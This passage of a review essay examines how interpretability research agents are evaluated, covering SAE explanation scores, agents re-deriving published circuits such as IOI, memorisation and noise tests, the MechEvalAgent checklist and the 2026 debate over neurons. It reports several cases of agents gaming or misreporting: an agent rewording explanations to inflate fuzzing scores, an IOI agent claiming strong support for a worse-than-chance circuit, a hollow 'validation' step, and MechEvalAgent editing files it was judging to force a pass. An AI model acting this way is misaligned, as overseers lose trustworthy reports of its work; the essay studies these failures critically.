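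The explanations of the random networks' features may be correct. A random network still receives the same vector each time a given word appears, and multiplying by random weights preserves much of the structure in those vectors, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to one particular word. "The word 'watermelon'" would be an accurate explanation of such a feature and easy to score.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the two kinds of network. For each feature they worked out what share p of its total activation falls on each distinct token, and computed the entropy

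H = −Σ p log₂ p

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rises from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but tends to stay low in random networks. The control with meaningless inputs also had high entropy throughout, so entropy is not a measure of abstraction. But the trained networks did have something that the random ones lacked, and the explanation scores missed it. Heap and colleagues add that SAEs may well capture what a trained network has learned, but that a high average score is not evidence of it.

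Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their most successful baseline, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, detection scores for these features averaged 0.87, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. These features were only partly random, which weakens the comparison as evidence against the scores. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, and the part of the SAE that determines when each feature activates was still trained. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed that part at random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

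### How far the settings move the score

A score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports what happens to the scores of the same features when researchers change one setting at a time: the corpus, the random draw of passages from it, the model that writes the explanations, or the wording of a finished explanation. The researchers used two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

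ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means a feature keeps the same score in every setting. An ICC near 0 means the differences between features are mostly noise, and estimates can be slightly negative. By convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
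|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that explains | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Every type of score agreed poorly between two random draws from the same corpus. With simulation or detection, the ten best features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. A feature might score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because it may respond to different things there, but that can't explain differences between random draws from one corpus. Averages don't show this inconsistency, since the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora.

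Together, these settings accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, on every score and in both models. Researchers often use explanation scores to argue that a new type of SAE is better than an old one, but with only one corpus and one random draw, they can't tell whether the SAE or the sample caused the difference in scores.

The last row of the table matters most for agents. Detection and simulation scores hardly change when someone rewords an explanation, but fuzzing scores change a lot. An agent that tries many wordings and keeps the highest-scoring one can therefore raise its fuzzing score without learning anything about the feature. In InterpAgent's work on the French feature, one revision ranked first only because of its fuzzing score.

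These results come from one scoring model, Gemini Flash, and one layer of each subject model, and the researchers do not claim that they hold generally. The low reliability of fuzzing is surprising given its good agreement with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study, and may be partly due to differences in how each group set up the task.

### What a correct prediction leaves out

The usual scores do not test whether a feature labelled "harmful requests" activates on every harmful request, because the random passages they use will rarely contain a harmful request on which the feature fails to activate.

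*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures how often a feature activates on new text that resembles the text it is known to activate on. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini saw 15 activating examples, without an explanation of the feature, and wrote ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. Among 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

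To check whether the new texts were at fault, annotators compared each text with a feature's activating examples without knowing where the text came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. The features had therefore failed to activate on text that people could not tell apart from the examples.

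Most high-scoring features did well on this test, but low sensitivity becomes more common as dictionaries grow. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature such as "algebra" takes over some of the cases that a general one such as "mathematics" should cover. The true figures for large dictionaries may differ, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that need a long context, which made up 79% of the sample in the widest dictionary.

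An explanation can also be true of a feature and still fail to identify it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that interpretability researchers had labelled by hand in two language models. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features.

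Picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about seven features. Most current scores cannot detect this ambiguity because they test an explanation against one feature at a time. If "plural nouns" predicts the activations of 101 features well, it gets a high score for each of them.

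The features that share a label are distinct, but many of them are related, and some may represent the same concept at successive layers. The shared label reflects a real relationship in those cases but hides a difference in others. For example, according to the labellers' notes, one "plural nouns" feature activates in algebra, another in scientific text and another in several languages. McCann expects different features to receive the same label even more often when a machine writes the labels, since it searches for whatever scores well, but has not measured this.

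### The case for keeping the scores

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* ends by defending the scores it criticises, because no other method yet covers millions of features. Scoring is cheap, and nobody is going to pay experts to examine every feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that a score reflects both the quality of the explanation and the quality of the feature. Researchers can still use scores to compare two explainers if they keep the features, passages and scoring model fixed, or to compare two sets of features if they keep the explainer fixed. They need to repeat either comparison on several random draws.

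Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and graded the evidence for a feature's description. They consider the support weak if the description rests only on selected activating examples, and moderate if it predicts activations on unseen text, which is what the usual scores test. Strong support requires testing the description against hard negatives and counterexamples, and showing that it distinguishes the feature from similar ones. On this view, the scores are a reasonable first filter, which researchers can strengthen.

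**Random baselines.** Researchers can score features from a randomised network or SAE in the same way and report how much higher the real features score. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares several measures on image models. Those that match features with human-annotated concepts clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones and from random activations. But a feature can score well on these measures only if somebody has already annotated its concept, so they are a poor guide to new concepts.

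**Hard negatives** are passages that resemble the activating ones but should not activate the feature. The label for InterpAgent's French feature scored well on detection, but targeted prompts showed that it was wrong. McCann proposes drawing hard negatives from the feature's closest neighbours in the dictionary. The scoring model is given one passage that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and has to use the explanation to tell which is which. The explanation "plural nouns" would score about 50% against another plural-noun feature, however well it predicts activations. The test would cost about 32 times as much as detection, and McCann has not yet run it. McCann also proposes a cheaper method, dividing a label's score by the number of features that share the label, but an agent could easily escape the penalty by rewording "plural nouns" as "nouns in the plural".

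Knowing when a feature activates is not always enough to determine the effect of changing it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves this for a broad class of cases. Ordinary prompts show how a model responds only to the activations they produce, and an intervention may create activations that none of those prompts produce. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature with the strongest statistical link to the answer barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

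Output tests can be done with little compute. Guo and colleagues estimate an intervention's effect from the model's gradients, which takes one backward pass per prompt. For interventions that removed a single feature and had any effect, this estimate got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from activations alone were right in 17–35%, which is worse than guessing.

Output tests need baselines too. Korznikov and colleagues tried to use SAEs to change one fact about a city without changing the others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. SAEs with nearly random directions scored 0.73, and normal SAEs scored 0.72.

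### What an agent learns to look for

An agent that keeps whatever scores best on detection or fuzzing is searching for a short sentence that another language model can use to sort a sample of passages. For many features, that sentence is also a good description. When it isn't, discovering this doesn't improve the agent's score. A few more experiments on "to date" would make the explanation more accurate but lower its score, and steering would use up the budget without changing the score. McCann predicts that such an agent will drift towards generic labels. In the "so far" case, the winning label was instead narrower than the expert's, but in both cases the winning label is easy to apply.

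This scoring works against an agent that has found something new. When Lettvin's group coined the term "convexity detector", they also had to state the conditions for a response. A scoring model would not know what a newly coined term meant, so the agent would have to define it, including its conditions and exceptions. Explanations of that kind did badly in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study. An explanation using Faraday's lines of force, which baffled most of his contemporaries, would have had the same problem.

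Hard negatives would reward an agent for working out the exact conditions, and output tests would reward it for steering. Neither would help with unfamiliar terms. It might help to give the scoring model a few example passages along with the new term. But the examples alone might account for the score, so researchers would also have to score them without the term. The difference between the two scores would measure what the new concept adds.

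## When an agent matches published findings, has it discovered anything?

Researchers can score an explanation of a single feature by comparing it with recorded activations. An explanation of an attention head in a circuit is harder to score because it describes what the head does, such as copying a name to the end of a sentence. Researchers therefore often test agents on circuits that people have already explained and check whether the agents reach the same explanations. Haklay and colleagues did this with six published analyses, then examined how much evidence a match provides.

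### Six circuits with published answers

The best known of the six analyses describes the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". In the published account, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end. The other analyses cover the same task in a second model, Pythia-160M, and four further tasks: giving a plausible end year for a war, completing acronyms, recalling the colour of an object, and recalling which object is in which box.

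Haklay and colleagues built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1. They told it which components belonged to each circuit, and it studied the components one at a time, starting from 20 prompts and some initial measurements. In each round it interpreted the latest results, wrote down several hypotheses and proposed experiments to decide between them. Its instructions required it to use activation patching, and it stopped when it considered a hypothesis proved. Claude then sorted the components into groups by function, without further experiments.

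Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) is one of the published name movers. The agent saw that this head attends to the person who isn't giving anything. It then tried other verbs, changed the order of the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head picks out the human recipient of an action and doesn't respond to companies. The published description has no such restriction. But the agent also concluded that head 9.9 works out who the recipient is, whereas in the published account earlier heads largely do this. An agent that explains one component at a time can easily make this mistake.

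Haklay and colleagues scored the agent by having GPT-5 match each explanation to the closest published description for that circuit. They also measured how much the agent's groups overlapped with the published ones. For comparison, they gave the same Claude model a fixed batch of results from all the tools and asked for an explanation in one pass.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, over about 4.5 rounds per component. Its accounts were fairly close to the human ones, but overall no closer than the one-shot system's.

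Part of the reason may be that the comparison is coarse. GPT-5 had only two to seven descriptions to choose from. In the circuit for end years, one published group contains all the attention heads and the other all the blocks of neurons, so a system could sort every component correctly by its type alone. The finding about companies could not raise the agent's score, because the published description contains nothing to match it. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and refine hypotheses a key advantage, and point out that comparing final answers gives no credit for it. That criticism is fair, but it also means the comparison provides no evidence that the experiments improved the explanations.

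### When the published answer is doubtful

An agent can also lose marks for a correct answer. The published label for head 2.6 in Pythia-160M is "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then ran 150 passages of general text through the model, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

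The published analysis of the box task describes 40 heads in Llama-7B as "value fetchers", which find the correct object and copy it to the end. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Twenty-eight of them attended most to the correct object in less than half of the examples. Head 15.5 fits the label well, attending most to the correct object in 90% of examples. Head 24.5 did so in only 17%, and in 66% the logit lens showed it promoting a wrong object most strongly. If the judge compared an accurate description of head 24.5 with the published label, it would count the description as an error.

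Such labels may fail on new prompts even when the original experiments were sound. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports heads that passed three common tests: the model needed them, researchers could read the relevant information from them, and researchers could repair the model's answer on the same prompt. But the heads' computation did not transfer cleanly to other prompts.

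A benchmark can make it possible for agents to outscore experts. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) does this by scoring the features that agents choose on how those features behave. But the best agent scored 65.8 overall, while the experts' choices scored 85.6.

### Recall and informed guessing

The IOI analysis dates from 2022, and Claude had evidently learned it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit without giving it any tools, it assigned 16 of the 18 heads to their published groups, with two mistaken entries. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

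Memorisation was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task while working on it. Most of its explanations did not use the published terms, though the one-shot system did call head 9.9 a "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes, which one wouldn't expect from a model that had memorised the answers.

A model can also guess well without having memorised anything. Claude said it did not know the box-task circuit, then said such a circuit would have to link each object to its box, store the link, find the box in the question and retrieve the object. This broadly agrees with the published account. Few circuits have published explanations and their tasks are simple, so there are few plausible answers to choose from.

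Researchers can check whether an agent recalls a published finding before giving it any data. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does this for scientific formulas. A model receives only a description of the input and output variables and makes five attempts at the formula. If at least three match the best published one, the formula counts as recalled. Every model tested recalled the formula on 9.3% of the tasks. This kind of check can show that a model is able to recite an answer, but not whether it did so when working with the data.

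### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments on the IOI circuit, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before it saw them. They shuffled the numbers in each result, for example by giving each word's logit-lens probability to some other word, and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

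At α = 0 the agent sees the real data, and at α = 1 it sees only shuffled numbers. Both systems' accuracy stayed about the same up to α = 0.7, and then they became much less accurate. If they had been reciting the circuit from memory, their accuracy would have stayed the same at every α.

The drop rules out pure recitation. The flat stretch before it is ambiguous, since Claude may have been relying on memory or finding the real pattern despite the noise. As a hypothetical example of the second, suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the correct name in each of ten prompts. At α = 0.7, the name still gets 0.24, and some random token gets 0.56. The random token changes from prompt to prompt, but the correct name gets attention in all ten, so a careful reader with no memory of the circuit could still find it.

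The drop doesn't rule out that Claude uses the data to recognise a type of head it has read about and then fills in the rest from memory. Heavy noise would prevent both this and genuine reasoning.

Changing what the evidence supports is a stronger test than blurring the evidence. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. They ran each agent on the original data, on a version with the decisive evidence removed, and on a version edited to support a different answer. In one run, they deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed the gene was missing but still answered "PECAM1", and the benchmark marked this as correct.

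Agents built on Claude answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when the evidence was removed and followed the evidence when it was reversed. By that standard, accuracy was 41%. On ten tasks about genes, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%, so the agents had apparently relied more on what they already knew when they could see the names.

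These were biology questions, and the share may be quite different for circuits, but the method would work there too. Researchers could give an agent the results from a name mover head, labeled with the number of a head that has a different published role, and see whether the agent's explanation fits the results or the published role.

### Circuits with no published explanation to recall

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduce the risk of recall in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by using circuits that few people have written about. Their benchmark contains 84 small networks that other researchers built to carry out known programs, such as computing what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The program gives the correct role of each of the 163 components. They left out two IOI networks because agents might remember the answer.

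Their agent, HyVE, first observes a component, then proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, it tries another, up to three in all. The table shows how often HyVE correctly described the task of the whole circuit, with different language models and with parts of the loop removed:

| Model | Full loop | No observation | No testing |
|---|---|---|---|
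| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25% | 23% | 24% |

Experiments improved the results for every model, though only slightly for two. This is better evidence for the value of experiments than the comparison on published circuits, where the one-shot system did as well as the agent. Descriptions of individual components were weaker, averaging at most 0.59 out of 1.

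Khan and colleagues also tested the agent on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, which was published after the reported training cutoffs of the models behind the agent. One of the circuit's heads attends mostly to the third number, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 first supposed that it was the main carrier of that number. Removing the head made no difference to accuracy, so Claude revised its explanation and proposed that the head was a backup. It then removed the head together with the two that normally carry the number, and accuracy fell further than when only those two were removed. Human raters judged that Claude described eight of the ten components correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini one. Gemini's errors often came from treating what the logit lens showed as a cause.

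A correct answer doesn't guarantee that an agent ran the right experiments. On 31 of the benchmark's circuits, the general-purpose agent Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs and never loaded the network.

### Swapping one head for another

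Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. They exchange two sets of weights separately. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which positions a head attends to, and the output and value weights (OV) determine what it passes on. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

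dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token. It is zero if nothing changes.

A good grouping should put heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

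s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. For the two systems, the table gives the average over repeated runs, with the best run in brackets.

| Circuit | Random | Experts | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
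| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

Both systems beat random grouping in every case, but their average scores were mostly well below the experts'. Again the agent had no consistent advantage over the other system. Its best acronym grouping scored almost twice as high as the experts', but comparing it with the published groups would have shown only that they differed. Since the measure needs no answer key, researchers could also use it to choose among several runs on a circuit that nobody has explained.

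The measure tests only how heads are grouped, so a system that grouped them perfectly could score well even if it gave every group the wrong name. Unimportant heads may also appear similar, because swapping two heads that barely affect the output changes little, even if they do quite different things. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

### Judging the research instead of the answer

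Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, introduced MechEvalAgent, which evaluates how interpretability research was done. It takes a project's plan, code, data and report, and a set of agents built on Claude Code works through 23 yes-or-no checks:

- Nine checks of coherence compare the plan, the code, the results and the conclusions.
- Eleven checks of reproducibility cover whether the code runs and whether a fresh session of the model, without access to the report, gets the same results.
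- Three checks of generalisability try the findings on another model or new data, and the method on a similar task.

Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 projects. In ten, an agent had tried to replicate known results, including the IOI circuit. In another ten, an agent had investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Human researchers had produced the other ten.

Of the 30 projects, 93% failed at least one reproducibility check and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures overstate the problems because a project had to pass a check in all three runs of the evaluation to be counted as passing it. One check also penalises repetitive code, and human reviewers usually disagreed with its verdicts. Repeating the experiments gave noticeably different numbers in 37% of projects but a different conclusion in only 3%.

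Some individual failures were serious. The agent replicating the IOI circuit wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit had scored −4.2% of the full model's performance, which is worse than chance. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was repeating a conclusion it remembered. In a project on unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes an agent whose "validation" only checked that a component was on the list the agent had been given.

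Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. On reproducibility, it agreed with the reviewers 81% of the time when it could run the code, 57% when it could only read the code, and 26% when it saw only the report. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, with only one reviewing each project. MechEvalAgent also tended to pass projects when a check was ambiguous, and in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was judging to justify a pass.

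This approach doesn't need published answers, so it works well when those answers are doubtful. It can also reveal faults in published work, and it showed that one human-written project lacked the code for two of its reported experiments.

*MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) deals less well with exploration. It argues that agents should submit a record of their detours as well, since these show whether an agent revises its hypotheses in response to evidence. Agents often keep their beliefs when the data contradict them, according to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026). Yet none of the 23 checks assesses whether the agent changed its mind when it should have. One check requires tests to confirm that each component does what the plan supposed, so an agent that honestly reported a refuted hypothesis could fail it.

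Judging experiments is also harder than judging answers. Khan and colleagues had two people rate the same outputs and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 for descriptions of components but only 0.37 for whether a planned experiment would test the hypothesis.

Memorisation remains the hardest problem. MechEvalAgent caught the IOI agent because the agent's results contradicted its conclusion. If they had agreed, the project could have passed whether or not the conclusion came from the experiments. The session that repeats the work has no access to the report, but it uses the same kind of model and may have memorised the same papers. Zhang and Li prove that no evaluation of a single run on the original data can determine whether the conclusion came from the experiments, because two agents can behave identically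 on those data and still respond differently when the evidence changes. An evaluator would have to rerun the research agent's code and also run the agent itself again on altered evidence.

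## What did agents contribute to the 2026 dispute over neurons?

Agents can also work on questions that have no published answer to match. In the autumn of 2026, interpretability researchers asked again whether people can understand a language model by studying its individual neurons, a question many of them had considered settled. Researchers at the company Goodfire had agents experiment on neurons and describe them, while people reinterpreted old evidence and proposed new terms.

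### The tangled knot

The case against neurons began with image networks. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the model's last layer seemed to consist almost entirely of such mixtures. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons combines unrelated things in the same neuron. The network could combine them in many almost equally good ways, so knowing which things share a neuron would tell a researcher very little. Researchers would first have to unmix the network with a second model, such as an SAE, and study that instead.

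Early results from language models also suggested that most neurons are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons, about 1.7% of them counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

Some researchers kept working on neurons anyway. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and built a pipeline that traces circuits directly through neurons. Their work came before the essay that made the return to neurons famous.

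### Cats, cars and "do it yourself"

Nick Cammarata had helped develop the older view. He worked on early studies of individual neurons and started the OpenAI project. In October 2026, by then at Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of about 26,000 words that he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic examples.

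The cat-and-car neuron is one of them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share. In Steinle's terms, the V shape would be the indispensable condition, and the kind of object would not matter. This reading is easy to test, because a V shape in a picture with no cat or car should also activate the neuron.

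Another classic example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit like it, so an influential account of how networks store concepts relied on a single case.

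Cammarata also ran new experiments, which are stronger evidence than re-examining old pictures. InceptionV1 has a design flaw that leaves its later layers overloaded. Later improvements in network design happen to fix this, so he trained a version with those improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version.

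He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated things when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have had many neurons that did so. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. According to the summary of the essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), layers that Cammarata shrank to very few neurons also seemed to stay interpretable, and SAEs mostly found copies of neurons that were already there.

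Cammarata proposes a new term, "recursive generalization", for the mixtures that remain. During training, a neuron develops offshoots of its original job, and then offshoots of those. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't seen how each step led to the next might think the finished neuron combined two unrelated things.

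The concept needs limits to be useful, because a person can connect almost any two things with enough intermediate steps, and a researcher who expects a connection will usually find one. Saved copies of the model from different stages of training offer some protection. They will show whether a neuron detected "diy" before the full phrase. If two meanings appeared independently and somebody thought of the link afterwards, the copies should show that too. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, but in a stricter test, people would specify beforehand which sequences would count against it.

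### What "90%" counts

The essay's best-known number is Cammarata's estimate, from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of "neuron poles" do a single main job, though many of these also do related minor jobs. About 7% do two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a function called SiLU:

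a = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers near zero. So the activation a is large only when the gate is open, and it then has the same sign as the up value. The neuron adds a × w to the model's internal state, where w is a fixed list of numbers. A positive activation adds a multiple of w and a negative one subtracts it, so the two can have very different effects. The 90% would be lower if it counted whole neurons, because a neuron with one job at each pole has two jobs.

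The estimate also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata accepts that the figure changes with this threshold and with what counts as one thing. He included it because early readers wanted a rough number, and he warns against treating it as precise. When he considered only strong activations in smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

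### Goodfire's measurements

In November 2026 Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. Cammarata is one of the paper's authors. The paper studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

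Tigges and colleagues name three results that would have counted against neurons. The first would have been finding that individual neurons rarely have an identifiable role and that only clusters or directions make sense. The second would have been finding that neurons respond strongly to such a wide range of inputs that no short description could cover it. The third would have been finding that descriptions are too imprecise to predict when, and how strongly, a neuron activates. The essay grew out of months of looking at neurons, but its companion set out to test whether the resulting picture was right.

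The researchers first checked how many activations the model needs. They removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations each time the model processed text. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd, so a description of only those activations still covers most of what the neuron does.

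To count a neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate it on a given input and which later neurons use its output. They then sorted these small circuits into clusters, which they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Others had several important modes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

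This method changes what counts as one job for a neuron. Researchers used to compare the passages that activate a neuron and conclude that it had more than one job if the passages had nothing obvious in common. Under the new definition, such passages can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way. A good reason to prefer this definition is that it reflects how the model uses the neuron. But a neuron with one mode may still lack a single concept that a person would recognise, so the mode counts and the older ratings do not measure quite the same thing.

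Tigges and colleagues also included random directions as baselines in this part of the study. These baselines matter because Heap and colleagues had found that features from a network with random weights can get good explanation scores. A small number of modes is evidence for studying neurons only if arbitrary combinations of neurons don't have equally few.

### Descriptions that agents wrote

Research agents then ran experiments on the neurons and described each one in ordinary language. Tigges and colleagues evaluated the descriptions using detection, mode classification, simulation and input synthesis.

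In detection, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would activate on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy because random text contains few near misses, and the one-shot label that missed the French in InterpAgent's feature also scored 0.89 on detection. A high score also does not mean that a description would reliably find a neuron's activations in a large corpus. If one passage in a hundred activated a neuron, and the judge was wrong 5% of the time on both activating and non-activating passages, only about one in six of the passages it picked would activate the neuron.

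Mode classification concerns a neuron's separate modes as well as whether it activates. This is a useful addition for neurons with more than one mode, because a description that covers only the main mode can score well on detection if the other modes are rare.

The simulation test is harder. A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from removing the neuron these predictions could repair. They expressed this as a share of the most that could be restored:

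share recovered = damage repaired by the simulation / damage that could be repaired

Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. If removing a neuron did 100 units of damage and a replacement could repair at most 80, the simulated activations would repair about 58. Unlike a correlation, this measure gives more weight to the activations that affect the model's output. Bills and colleagues used a similar test on GPT-2, though they compared the simulated neuron with its average activation. The 73% figure applies only to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues also found easiest to describe.

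In input synthesis, a model used the description to write text that should activate the neuron. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, though not necessarily everything that does. MAIA also created an image that activated a neuron more than any photograph in its collection, but then gave the neuron a label that fitted only that scene.

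Together, simulation and input synthesis support the descriptions better than the 95% figure does. But neither shows how much the agents' experiments helped. Measuring that would require comparing the agents' descriptions with one-shot descriptions of the same neurons on the same tests.

### The same test on 23 models

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed for each token.

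| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply.

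Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when all its neurons are counted. Goodfire left intact a shared expert that processes every token. Including that expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

The post's title goes further than its evidence. A model can use 286,000 neurons on one token even if each has a single, easily described function, and inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% claim. The study does show why a large model would be hard to understand even if its neurons were easy to describe. Explaining one predicted word would require putting together an enormous number of them, and that number grows with the size of the model.

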